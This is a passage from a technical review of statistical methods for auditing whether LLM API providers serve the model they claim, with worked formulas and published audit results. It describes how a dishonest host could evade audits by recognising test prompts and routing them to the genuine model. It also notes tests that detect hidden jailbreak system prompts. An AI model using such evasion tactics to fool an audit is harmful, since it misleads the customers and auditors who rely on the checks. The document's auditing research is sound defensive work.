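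The controlled comparison by Cai and colleagues suggests a smaller effect, at least for large models. The FP8 copy of Llama 3 70B scored only 0.33 points lower than the original on MMLU and 0.87 points lower on GSM8K, and almost the same on another set of math problems. On GPQA Diamond, the copy scored 33.21% and the original 29.55%, so an auditor relying on that benchmark would have judged the quantized copy to be the better model.

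### How many questions an audit needs

Suppose the reference answers 78% of questions correctly and the auditor wants to detect a host that answers 77%. The auditor accepts a 5% false-positive rate and wants 80% power. If each service gets its own random sample of questions, the number of questions per service is approximately:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, and 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to the chosen error rates. With 0.78 and 0.77:

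n = 6.185 × (0.1716 + 0.1771) / 0.0001 ≈ 21,600

Halving the drop quadruples the number of questions an auditor needs to detect it. The auditor would need about 195,000 questions per service to detect the 0.33-point drop that Cai and colleagues measured for the FP8 copy.

A much weaker substitute is far easier to detect. Llama 3 8B scored 62.76% on MMLU, about 15 points below the 70B model, so by the same formula, detecting the substitution takes only about 105 questions. Differences that large usually remain when the engine changes. Pape and colleagues found that their models ranked in the same order in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark.

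The cost depends mostly on the length of the answers. Gao, Wang and Yu found prices of $0.20 to $0.65 per million tokens for gpt-oss-120b. If each question and its answer total 1,000 tokens, 21,600 questions cost $4 to $14 at each service. With long reasoning, they put the cost at $0.006 to $0.030 per correct answer, or roughly $100 to $500 for the audit. For a model priced at $40 per million output tokens, answers of 2,000 tokens would cost about $1,700 at each service.

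The auditor can save money by giving both services the same questions, because questions that both get right or both get wrong then add no noise. If exactly one service is right on a share d of the questions, the formula becomes approximately:

n = 6.185 × d / (p₁ − p₂)²

If d is 10%, the auditor needs about 6,200 questions instead of 21,600.

But detecting a one-point drop does not show what caused it. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) tested three models with five inference frameworks on six benchmarks in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend*. They attribute roughly 39% of the variation in scores under default settings to the framework, and the rest to random sampling and different default settings. Any of these could easily lower an honest host's score by a point. A benchmark is therefore good evidence against a host that serves a much weaker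 model, but a poor way to detect reduced precision.

### When small differences matter

Some measurable differences may not matter to the customer. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared the short answers of six outside hosts of a DeepSeek model with those of the official API, and all six differed. The size of the difference had little detectable relation to accuracy on GPQA Diamond. A customer who only needs answers to questions like those in GPQA Diamond may have no reason to reject any of the six.

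Differences between hosts may matter more on long tasks, because each step gives the model another chance to make a mistake. Wu and colleagues also ran Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks. DigitalOcean, the host whose answers occasionally strayed furthest from the reference, passed 82.6% of the quarter of tasks that relied least on the model's output and 13.6% of the quarter that relied most on it. But long tasks tend to be harder on any host, and the gap between DigitalOcean and the comparison host did not grow steadily with length. Timeouts or rate limits could also have contributed. Still, a customer who uses a model for long programming tasks would learn more from testing it on such tasks than on multiple-choice questions.

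### How a dishonest host can pass

A host that hides its temperature setting can blame a low score on a high temperature. This excuse is weak if the temperature is known to be 1 or lower, because Cai and colleagues found that scores on most benchmarks varied little between runs at those temperatures. Moonshot's settings check makes the excuse less plausible for Kimi, because a host has to enforce Moonshot's rules for settings before its scores count.

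Special treatment of known questions is harder to rule out. A host can route benchmark questions it recognises to the genuine model, or answer them with text that the genuine model wrote earlier. Anyone can download the 2,000 Kimi requests that EvalScope uses, so a host could also recognise the verifier's requests and treat them the same way.

New, private questions make it harder for a host to give test questions special treatment, although it may still recognise them by their style. OpenRouter's tool-call error rate comes from customers' real requests, so a host can't improve it by handling only test questions well. But that rate only measures whether tool calls are valid, so a cheaper model that reliably produces valid calls would pass. Customers can cover part of this gap by mixing private tasks from their own work, with answers they have already checked, into their ordinary requests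 to the host.

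## Testing whether two sets of answers come from the same model

A benchmark scores each answer as right or wrong and ignores the rest of the text. Tests that compare the text itself can detect a difference from a few hundred answers, even on tasks with no right answer. The two main tests need nothing from the provider except its answers. Model Equality Testing, by Gao and colleagues, compares a batch of the endpoint's answers with a batch from a trusted source. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead ranks each of the endpoint's answers among many answers from a local copy of the claimed model.

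### The distance between two batches of answers

If an endpoint runs the claimed model, its answers should resemble the reference answers about as much as the reference answers resemble one another. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far this is from being true. It uses a kernel, a function k that scores the similarity of two answers to the same prompt. Let y and y′ be two answers from the reference model P, and let z and z′ be two answers from the endpoint Q. Then:

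MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

E stands for the average over pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues use the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two answers have the same token:

k(y, y′) = Σ 1{yᵢ = y′ᵢ} over positions i = 1 to L

L is the maximum length, and padding fills up shorter answers. Suppose the prompt is "Today the sky is", each service answers three times, and each word is one token:

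| Reference model | Endpoint |
|---|---|
| blue and clear | grey and cloudy |
| blue and bright | grey and dull |
| blue but clear | grey but cloudy |

The three pairs of reference answers match in 2, 2 and 1 positions, which is an average of 5/3. The endpoint's pairs also average 5/3. The nine pairs that take one answer from each service have only 5 matches in total, an average of 5/9. So:

MMD = 5/3 + 5/3 − 2 × 5/9 = 2.22

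The auditor can use a permutation test to check whether 2.22 is unusually large. If both services run the same model, it shouldn't matter which answer came from which service. The auditor therefore recalculates the MMD for every way of splitting the six answers into two groups of three. There are ten such splits, including the original, and none of the other nine gives an MMD above 0.56. The p-value is the share of splits with an MMD at least as large as the original one, which here is 1 in 10. That is the lowest p-value possible with three answers from each service, so an auditor who requires one below 5% needs more answers.

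The other method is simulation. The auditor draws both batches from the reference model, calculates the MMD between them, and repeats this many times to learn how large the MMD gets by chance. Gao and colleagues did this 1,000 times in most of their experiments. Simulation needs far more reference answers than permutation, but they found the two methods had similar power.

The Hamming kernel can miss differences between models because its MMD depends only on how often each token appears at each position. For example, suppose one model answers "heads tails" or "tails heads" with equal probability, and another answers "heads heads" or "tails tails" with equal probability. Both words are equally common in both positions for both models, so the MMD between them is zero. A kernel that counts only identical answers would distinguish them, but two 50-token answers are almost never identical, so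 a small sample has almost no matches to count. On the Wikipedia prompts described below, the test using this exact-match kernel flagged only 4% to 5% of altered models.

### What Model Equality Testing detects

Gao and colleagues asked each model to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages. They sampled up to 50 tokens per answer at temperature 1, with an average of ten answers per prompt, or 250 per model. The reference was the model at 32-bit precision, and the alternatives were copies at lower precision and a watermarked copy, whose word choices contain a statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its text later. At a 5% false-positive rate, the test had a median power of 77.4%.

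That median hides a lot of variation between models:

| Model | 4-bit copy flagged | 8-bit copy flagged | Watermarked copy flagged | Unaltered copy flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 79% | 100% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 62% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 54% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 72% | 4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12% | 6% | 43% | 6% |

For Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the test could barely distinguish an 8-bit copy from the original. At this sample size, it was also weak at detecting 16-bit copies, but that matters less because few customers would object to 16-bit weights.

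The test detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. An auditor may therefore be able to detect fine-tuning without guessing its subject. The test detected a change of temperature from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5 more reliably, at least 97% of the time on three models.

These precision results come from comparing tokens. Many APIs return only plain text, so an auditor often has to compare characters, which weakens the test. For Llama 3 8B, the test's power to detect the 4-bit copy fell from 93% to 38%, and its power to detect the 8-bit copy fell from 79% to 30%. Collecting 50 answers per prompt instead of ten raised power to 100% for the 4-bit copy and 96% for the 8-bit copy.

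Even when comparing characters, the test detected every replacement by a model from another family. Replacements within the Llama family were harder to detect. When Llama 3.1 8B replaced Llama 3.1 70B, which would save a provider a lot of money, the test detected the change only 53% of the time. It detected an 8-bit copy of the 70B model 99% of the time, although that is surely the milder change. The test is therefore a poor guide to how much worse a service has become.

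### The audit of Llama providers

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints that nine companies offered for four Llama models. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights, so the test rejected an endpoint only if its answers differed significantly from those of both versions. They compared answers character by character and used a stricter 1% false-positive rate. They repeated the test on several samples, and an endpoint failed if the test rejected it at least half the time. They also tested the two 8B models on code completion from the HumanEval benchmark and on questions from UltraChat, a set of chatbot instructions.

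Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed. Amazon and Perplexity failed on all four models, Groq on two and Fireworks on one. Azure, DeepInfra, Together, Replicate and Anyscale had no failures. A few results were close to the threshold. Amazon's Llama 3 70B failed with a rejection rate of 58% and Groq's Llama 3.1 70B with 59%, while Replicate's Llama 3 70B passed with 48%.

The audit didn't establish what any of the 11 endpoints were running. Perplexity's endpoints were the most unusual. When asked to continue a book citation, its Llama 3 8B repeatedly gave the same publisher and year, whereas the reference model varied them. A lower temperature than the one requested could cause this. But Perplexity's two 8B models also solved only 0% and 6% of the coding tasks, while their 32-bit references solved 17% and 67%, and a lower temperature alone probably wouldn't explain that.

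A failed test didn't always mean worse answers. Fireworks' Llama 3.1 8B failed the test but solved 68% of the coding tasks, nearly the same share as the reference. These coding scores are only a rough guide, because they cover 20 tasks and the auditors' own 16-bit copy of that model solved only 39%.

Gao and colleagues disclose that one of them, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed the audit. They say they shared nothing with the providers before publication, and they have released more than a million of the answers they collected so others can check the result. The audit is more than two years old, so it is poor evidence of what these companies serve today.

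### Ranking one answer among many

An auditor who has the claimed model's weights can learn more from each answer, because the local copy shows how likely every token was. The Rank-based Uniformity Test (RUT) uses this information. At each position in the answer, it ranks the whole vocabulary by the local copy's probabilities, so the most likely token has rank 1. The answer's score is its average log-rank:

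f(y, x) = (1/L) Σ log rank(yₜ) over positions t = 1 to L

Here L is the length of the answer. A four-token answer with ranks 1, 1, 3 and 2 has a score of (0 + 0 + 1.10 + 0.69)/4 = 0.45. A higher score means the answer is less typical of the local copy. Zhu and colleagues tried five scores, including ordinary log-likelihood, and chose log-rank because it best separated real models from altered ones.

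The auditor sends each prompt to the endpoint once and to the local copy m times. The position of the endpoint's answer among the local ones is then:

r = (1/m) × (number of local answers with a lower score + U × number with an equal score)

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties, for example between identical answers. Suppose 62 of 100 local answers score lower than the endpoint's answer and 4 score the same. If U is 0.5, r = (62 + 0.5 × 4)/100 = 0.64.

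If the endpoint runs the claimed model, its answer is another draw from the same distribution, so r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A substitute tends to choose tokens that the claimed model considers less likely, which pushes r towards 1. A lower temperature pushes r towards 0.

One value of r proves nothing, so the auditor collects one from each of n prompts, sorts them from smallest to largest and calculates the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

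ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]² over i = 1 to n

Here r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value, and (2i − 1)/(2n) is where it would be if the values were perfectly evenly spaced. With four prompts, the even positions are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If the observed values are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9:

ω² = 0.021 + 0.475² + 0.325² + 0.175² + 0.025² = 0.38

This isn't quite unusual enough to reject the hypothesis that the endpoint is honest. But if an audit with 100 prompts produced each of those four values 25 times, ω² would be 9.58, well above the value of about 0.46 that an honest endpoint exceeds in only 5% of large audits.

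### What the rank test detects

Zhu and colleagues tested RUT on real users' questions to ChatGPT, with 100 prompts, answers of up to 30 tokens and a temperature of 0.5. They compared it with the Hamming MMD test, which also used 100 API requests, but for ten answers to each of ten prompts. They averaged each test's statistical power over all shares of substituted requests, from 0% to 100%. A test that cannot detect substitution scores about 0.05 on this measure, because it still raises false alarms 5% of the time.

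| What the provider changed | RUT | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights (three models) | 0.39 to 0.64 | 0.21 to 0.63 |
| 8-bit weights (three models) | 0.05 to 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Hidden jailbreak prompt (two models) | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

RUT was better at detecting 4-bit weights and hidden prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit weights. RUT also had higher average power for detecting fine-tuned models. It detected changes during the first pass through 500 training examples, whether these were ordinary instructions or harmful questions and answers. It again had the highest power in comparisons between five open-weight models.

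RUT's advantage was less consistent on other kinds of prompt. On programming tasks, the MMD test was better at detecting the 4-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B, scoring 0.17 to RUT's 0.14. The comparison also somewhat favours RUT, which had 10,000 local answers to work with. The MMD test had only ten prompts, and Gao and colleagues had found that their test gains power when it covers more.

Zhu and colleagues then ran both tests repeatedly on four commercial endpoints. The figures are the share of trials in which each test found a difference from a local copy:

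| Endpoint | RUT | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B at Nebius | 96% | 94% |
| Llama 3.2 3B at Novita | 99% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B at Nebius | 31% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B at Hugging Face | 19% | 100% |

The disagreement over Mistral arose because Hugging Face's API left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. The Hamming kernel compares answers position by position, so almost no characters matched. After the researchers put the space back, the MMD test found a difference in only 21% of trials.

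Zhu and colleagues count an endpoint as different only if the tests find a difference in more than 50% of trials, so Gemma at Nebius passed. That threshold seems generous, because when they moved their own copy of Gemma to another type of GPU, the tests found a difference in only 6% and 8% of trials. There was probably a small difference at Nebius that 100 requests were too few to detect every time.

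### Access, cost and visibility

The tests differ most in the reference they need:

| | Model Equality Testing | RUT |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Answers from any trusted source | Local copy with token probabilities |
| API requests in the main experiments | 250 | 100 |
| Reference answers | 250 with permutation | 10,000 |
| Repeats each prompt | Yes | No |

Model Equality Testing also works for closed models, with the developer's own API or saved answers as the reference. It can compare two providers of a model too large to run locally, as Gao and colleagues did for Llama 3.1 405B. RUT is practical only for open-weight models, because the auditor has to compute the rank of every token.

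API charges for both tests are low. At the most expensive endpoint in the 2024 audit, the Wikipedia test cost $0.14 and the UltraChat test $0.93. At the cheapest, all three sets of prompts together cost less than $0.02. Even at Claude Fable 5.2's prices, 250 answers of 50 tokens would cost $0.50, plus the prompts and any reasoning. RUT needs fewer API requests but more local computation. Generating its 10,000 answers of 30 tokens each is a small job for a 9-billion-parameter model and a much bigger one for a model that needs several servers. The auditor can reuse these answers for every endpoint that claims to serve the same model with the same settings.

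The kernel in Model Equality Testing compares only answers to the same prompt, so the auditor has to send each prompt several times. These repeats make the test easier to notice, and a dishonest provider could look for them and send them to the genuine model. Caching is another problem, because a service that stores and reuses answers will give less varied answers than the reference.

RUT sends each prompt once and can use ordinary questions, so its requests look like normal traffic. But Zhu and colleagues did not test it against a provider that knows the method. Such a provider could predict which prompts would give unusual ranks and answer only those with the genuine model.

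Miao and colleagues offer a cheaper test for customers who don't have the weights. Like Bruckner's one-word fingerprints, it compares how often each service gives each answer to a simple choice. An audit uses five prompts and 250 requests, and costs $0.003 to $0.048 on the four models they priced. Each prompt gives its own p-value pⱼ, and the Cauchy combination test merges the J of them. With equal weights, the formulas are:

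T = (1/J) Σ tan[(0.5 − pⱼ)π]

p = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π

If one prompt gives a p-value of 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.005. One prompt can therefore be enough to tell the two models apart, even if the other four don't. The test has high power against full substitution among 16 models. However, its requests are short and repetitive, so a provider could learn to recognise them.

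### Why a rejection does not identify the cause

Each of these tests checks whether two distributions are equal, and many things besides the model can make them unequal, including hidden prompts. Zhu and colleagues count this sensitivity as a success when RUT detects a hidden jailbreak prompt, while Wang and colleagues, who built AgentProv, count the same sensitivity as a false alarm when a harmless system prompt causes a rejection.

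In one experiment with added system prompts, a prompt consisting of a single space made Model Equality Testing wrongly reject three of five models and RUT wrongly reject one. RUT wrongly rejected two of the five when the prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", and all five when it was a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. The two tests also disagreed about three of the nine OpenRouter endpoints that Wang and colleagues examined, so an accusation can depend on which test the auditor chose.

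An auditor can still rule out some explanations after a rejection. Gao and colleagues checked that their local prompts had the same number of tokens as the APIs reported, which helps rule out a different prompt format or added text. Reading some of the answers can expose a formatting fault like the missing space. The auditor can also repeat the test against local copies with other temperatures or precisions. If one matches, its settings are a plausible explanation, though another change could produce similar answers.

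Both tests can have very little power if they allow in advance for many settings an honest provider might use. With that allowance, neither test detected a substitute model answering one request in ten in *API-TAIL*'s short-answer audits.

### Why a pass does not certify the endpoint

A pass means only that the auditor found no significant difference on that day, using those prompts and that many answers. Its value depends on which substitutions the audit would have caught. Gao and colleagues measured this by running the 2024 audit on copies they had altered. The audit flagged 4-bit copies of all four Llama models every time. It flagged the 8-bit copy 92% of the time for Llama 3.1 70B, but only 12% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and never for Llama 3 8B. A provider that passed on Llama 3 8B was therefore almost certainly not serving that kind of 4-bit copy, but it could easily have been serving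 an 8-bit one.

Even these figures apply only to the copies tested. Together had disclosed that it used quantization, yet the test never rejected its Llama 3.1 70B endpoint. If that endpoint was quantized, Together's method must have changed the answers much less than the 8-bit method that Gao and colleagues used. An auditor who reports a pass should state which substitutes the same test would have caught, and how often.

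## Detecting substitution of only some requests or turns

A provider that substitutes a model for only some requests saves less money but is harder to catch. If it picks one request in ten at random, an auditor who sends 20 requests has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of getting no substituted answers. An auditor who sends 200 will almost certainly get some, about 20 on average, but still has to notice them among about 180 genuine answers.

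### How dilution weakens a test

Tests that compare whole batches of answers lose power quickly as the substituted share falls. The kernel formula in Model Equality Testing, for example, gives the squared MMD between two batches. If a random share ρ of the answers comes from the substitute, then:

MMD²(P_spec, P_actual) = ρ² × MMD²(P_spec, P_alt)

Replacing 20% of requests reduces the squared MMD to 4% of its value under full substitution, and replacing 10% reduces it to 1%, while the random noise in the measurement stays about the same size. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from 8-bit copies of two 70-billion-parameter Llama models with answers from the originals. At 20% substitution, the test's power fell to about 0.05, the same as its false-positive rate, so it did no better than chance.

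Batch tests can still detect changes cruder than a swap to an 8-bit copy, even when only a small share of requests is affected. The rank test by Zhu and colleagues had an average power of about 0.89 over all shares from 0% to 100% for most of the hidden jailbreak prompts they tried. If power rises with the share, the test must have detected more than half of the cases in which a quarter of requests were affected.

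The number of requests an audit needs depends on whether single answers can give the substitute away. Suppose a share q of the substitute's answers are ones that the claimed model almost never gives. The chance of seeing at least one of them in m requests is:

1 − (1 − ρq)^m

If ρ is 10% and q is 50%, the auditor needs 59 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one telltale answer. Halving ρ roughly doubles that number. But the auditor can treat a single telltale answer as proof of substitution only if an honest endpoint hardly ever produces one. To keep the false-positive rate at 5% over 59 requests, an honest endpoint must produce such an answer less than about once in 1,200 requests.

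If no single answer can reveal the substitution, the auditor has to detect a small shift in the average over many answers. Halving the fraction of substituted requests, ρ, halves that shift and quadruples the number of requests needed, because random noise in an average shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

Random strings often fall into the case that needs fewer requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* found that, for the median pair of commercial models, roughly 64 requests were enough to distinguish an honest endpoint from one that replaced 5% of requests, with 32 needed at 10%, 16 at 20% and 8 at 40%. These figures come from ranking honest and partly substituted batches against each other. An audit with a fixed threshold needs more requests. With 80 requests, it had a power of 0.85 when 30% were replaced and a false-positive rate of 1.7%, excluding pairs that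 were too similar to tell apart.

Power also depends heavily on which model is substituted for which. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) chose 25 questions that the claimed model answers correctly and some cheaper models get wrong. They asked each question five times, then simulated audits by mixing the models' stored answers. When 10% of the answers came from Claude Haiku 4.5, the audit flagged 94.1% of the mixtures if the claimed model was Claude Opus 5, but only 47.1% if it was GPT-6 Astra.

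GPT-6 Luna, a much cheaper model from the same developer as Astra, was far harder to detect. With Luna in Astra's place, the audit flagged none of the mixtures at 10% substitution, 4.0% at 25% and 77.7% at 50%. Wu, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that even these rates are optimistic, because they chose the questions using the same substitute answers that went into the mixtures.

They also sent the questions to 20 real resellers and gateways, and nine gave significantly different results from the official API for at least one model. One of them answered 71% of the Opus 5 questions correctly, compared with 97% for the official API. Either a single weaker model or a mixture of Opus 5 and a much weaker model could produce that score.

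### How API-TAIL finds individual odd answers

*API-TAIL* is a test designed to detect partial substitution of open-weight models. It relies on the fact that partial substitution adds a few answers that remain improbable under the claimed model at any temperature. An honest change in settings, such as a different temperature or a repetition penalty, instead makes all of an endpoint's answers somewhat more or less probable.

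The auditor first runs each answer through a local copy of the claimed model. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have a high surprisal. At position t and temperature T, let s_t(T) be the surprisal of the token in the answer. Let H_t(T) be the average surprisal of the tokens that the claimed model would itself produce there, and σ_t²(T) the variance. The standardized surprisal of the whole answer is:

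z(T) = Σ [s_t(T) − H_t(T)] / √[Σ σ_t²(T)]

Both sums run over all the tokens in the answer. Subtracting H_t(T) matters because some positions have many more plausible tokens than others. A character's name in a new story could be almost anything, so an unlikely token there is weak evidence of another model. An unlikely token after "The capital of France is" is much stronger evidence.

Suppose that at each of 20 positions the claimed model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%. Their surprisals are 0.105 and 2.303, the average is 0.325 and the variance is 0.434. An answer with two of the unlikely tokens is exactly what the claimed model would produce on average, and its z is 0. An answer with seven of them has:

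z = (7 × 2.303 + 13 × 0.105 − 20 × 0.325) / √(20 × 0.434) = 3.7

If the claimed model wrote the answer at temperature T, each difference s_t(T) − H_t(T) averages zero, whatever text came before it. The differences are therefore uncorrelated and their variances add, so z has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For long answers, z is approximately normal, so it should exceed 3 in about one of every 740 answers.

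The auditor doesn't know the provider's real settings, so the second step is to find one effective temperature for the whole batch. The test tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and chooses the one at which the scores of all N answers add up to as close to zero as possible:

T̂ = the T that minimises |Σ z_r(T)| over answers r = 1 to N

A few substituted answers change the temperature estimate only slightly. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B at a true temperature of 0.5, the estimate was 0.498 with no substitution and 0.567 with one request in ten substituted. The substituted answers therefore still stand out after the alignment.

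Finally, the auditor counts the answers with z(T̂) above 3 and flags the endpoint if the count exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the auditor generates answers locally under 16 to 19 legitimate settings, including penalties, a default system prompt and lower precision, and chooses a value that keeps the false alarm rate to 5% under every setting, as the composite null requires.

Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit the temperature, would work less well. It gives more weight to answers with a large variance, whereas *API-TAIL* weights all answers equally and so centres the scores that it counts. In a comparison on long Qwen answers, penalties left a larger number of honest answers looking odd when the temperature was fitted by maximum likelihood. This raised the threshold from 5 to 10 odd answers out of 200 and reduced power from 0.69 to 0.06.

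### What API-TAIL detects and misses

The evaluation used real answers from 26 honest endpoints, 17 for Qwen3.8-27B and nine for Gemma 4 31B. Short answers had up to 30 tokens at a fixed temperature, and long answers had up to 400 tokens with each provider's default settings. The main results for audits of 200 requests were:

| Claimed model and answers | Odd answers allowed | Highest false-positive rate | Power at 10% substitution |
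|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | 7 | 0.035 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | 5 | 0.002 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 4 31B, short | 8 | 0.003 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 4 31B, long | 5 | 0.069 | 1.00 |

Each row gives the false-positive rate for the honest endpoint with the highest rate. For Qwen, the substitute was the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, and for Gemma, it was a smaller model from the same family. Across all the substitutes, the test's power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute, claimed model and answer length, with a median of 0.99.

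Power falls at lower substitution shares partly because an audit contains fewer substituted answers that could look odd. An audit of short Qwen answers needs eight odd answers to flag an endpoint. At 10% substitution, about 20 answers are substituted, so fewer than half of them have to look odd. At 5%, only about ten are substituted, so most of them have to look odd. Power against the previous release fell to 0.09 at 5% substitution, but a DeepSeek model was different enough from Qwen for the test to detect it 76% of the time.

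All three weak results involved the previous release. Two were for short answers, and doubling the audit to 400 requests raised their power from 0.33 to 0.62 and from 0.42 to 0.71. The third was for long answers on the developer's own platform, where power was 0.00 with both 200 and 400 requests. Even with one request in four replaced, it never exceeded 0.07.

The test detected the same release 69% of the time in long answers when another provider served it, so the difference must come from how the developer serves the model. The developer's default settings may exclude unlikely tokens, which would remove the oddities that the test counts. Because the two releases are the same size and cost about the same to run, the failure matters less for detecting cost-cutting than for detecting a provider that has not upgraded, or for customers whose software depends on the new release.

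The finding that two rival tests had no power deserves some caution. *API-TAIL* used its own adaptations of the rank test and Model Equality Testing, both with thresholds that cover all the legitimate settings. The adapted equality test also used only two answers per prompt from each side, while Gao and colleagues used an average of ten. A further check on Qwen with ten answers per prompt also found zero power against both substitutes it tried, even with a quarter of requests replaced. The rival tests are plausibly weak here, because a change of temperature shifts their results for the whole batch and forces a high threshold. But neither was designed for such a wide range of settings, and an auditor who knows the provider's settings would not need to allow for all of them.

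The test is also less reliable for some unusual endpoints. Five Gemma endpoints that advertised 4-bit weights failed between 2% and 53% of long-answer audits. An auditor should therefore check the advertised precision before treating a failure as evidence of another model.

One audit costs less than $0.16 in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on one GPU. The auditor needs the full weights, because the tokens that help detect substitution are often too unlikely to appear among the 20 log probabilities that some APIs return. When the test used only the top 20, its power on long Qwen answers fell from 0.69 to 0.08.

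### Estimating how many requests are affected

A customer who wants a refund, or a regulator who has to judge how serious a case is, needs to know the share of requests affected. Telltale answers can provide an estimate. Let f be the share of telltale answers from the endpoint, a the share from the genuine model and q the share from the substitute. Then:

ρ̂ = (f − a) / (q − a)

If 1% of the genuine model's answers, 61% of the substitute's and 13% of the endpoint's are telltales, the estimated share of answers from the substitute is (13 − 1)/(61 − 1), or 20%. In tests with known substitutes, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* reports a typical error of about 4 percentage points. If the auditor doesn't know the substitute, assuming that all of its answers are telltales gives a minimum share, which here is about 12%.

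Miao and colleagues jointly estimate the substitute's identity and the share of requests it answers. They take the stored answer frequencies of the claimed model and each candidate, and find the mixture that makes the endpoint's answers most probable. In their simulations, the error in the estimated share decreased as the number of requests grew. They point out that the method could also check a declared fallback. If a relay says it uses a second model only when overloaded, the auditor can estimate how often it uses that model.

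*SLICE* (2026) addresses the false accusations that can result when an auditor checks results as they come in. An auditor who recalculates an ordinary confidence interval for the share of substituted answers after every answer, and stops as soon as the interval excludes zero, will accuse honest providers too often. *Confidence sequences* avoid this because their ranges remain valid whenever the auditor stops.

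These estimates describe only the requests in the audit. A provider that substitutes mainly when its servers are busy could look almost honest to an auditor who sends everything at a quiet hour. The auditor should spread requests over different times and use the same kind of account as ordinary customers.

### Switching models in mid-conversation

A provider can also use the claimed model for the first turns of a conversation and a substitute for the rest. Later turns cost more because the customer's software resends the whole conversation with each turn. In eight-turn conversations that Tian studied, the last four turns accounted for 79% of the input tokens. A relay that switched models after the fourth turn would save 52% to 61% of the bill.

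Substitution partway through a conversation is hard to detect because a model tends to imitate the style of the conversation so far. Tian trained a text classifier to recognise which model wrote a reply, then had substitutes take over conversations after the fourth turn. The table shows the share of the substitutes' next replies that the classifier identified as not coming from the claimed model. The last column shows the results for a classifier that was also trained on such takeovers.

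| Claimed model | Substitute | Own conversation | After takeover | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | MiniMax M3 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
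| GPT-6.1 Sol | MiniMax M3 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

The effect was much larger for Sonnet than for Sol. Retraining raised detection by 11 or 12 points when DeepSeek replaced Sonnet and when MiniMax replaced Sol, but did not change it when MiniMax replaced Sonnet. The classifier's training data did not include MiniMax, and a real auditor may not know which substitute to include.

Several experiments suggest that style causes the effect. Much of the effect disappeared when another model paraphrased the earlier turns. When the paraphrase was in a third model's style, the substitute's reply moved towards that model. Direct copying can't explain this, at least for DeepSeek, since only 1.3% of the eight-word sequences in its replies appeared earlier in the conversation. The effect was still almost as strong six turns after the switch.

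Tian's random-number probes still detected every substitute after a switch, but they also flagged genuine models. When asked for a random digit, Gemma 3 27B returned 3 in 94% of cases in a new conversation and 7 in 77% of cases after a long one. With thresholds set using new conversations, the probes flagged the genuine Sonnet in 28% of long conversations and the genuine Gemma in all of them. Model Equality Testing with references from new conversations did worse, wrongly rejecting each of nine genuine models at least 55% of the time.

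KBF's factual questions worked better. Tian tested a reduced version on two open-weight models, and it flagged 97% of conversations that included a substitute model and 3% of honest ones.

### Comparing replies to the same history

Tian's solution, called LINEUP, is to compare the relay's reply with replies that the genuine model gives to exactly the same conversation. At each audited turn, the auditor sends the full history and the customer's latest message to the developer's official API m times. A classifier then scores all the replies by how much they look like the claimed model's writing. The rank of the relay's reply is:

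u = [number of official replies with a lower score + V × (number with an equal score + 1)] / (m + 1)

V is a random number between 0 and 1. With four official replies, the relay's reply can rank in any of five places by score. u falls between 0 and 0.2 if the relay's reply scores lowest, and between 0.8 and 1 if it scores highest.

If the relay is honest, all five replies come from the same model with the same history and settings, so they are exchangeable. Each is equally likely to score lowest, and u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. This controls false positives however good or bad the classifier is, though a poor classifier makes the test miss more substitutes.

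One turn provides little evidence. Even if a substitute's reply always scored lowest of the five, u would be below 0.05 only a quarter of the time. LINEUP therefore combines k turns with Fisher's method:

F = −2 × (ln u₁ + ln u₂ + … + ln u_k)

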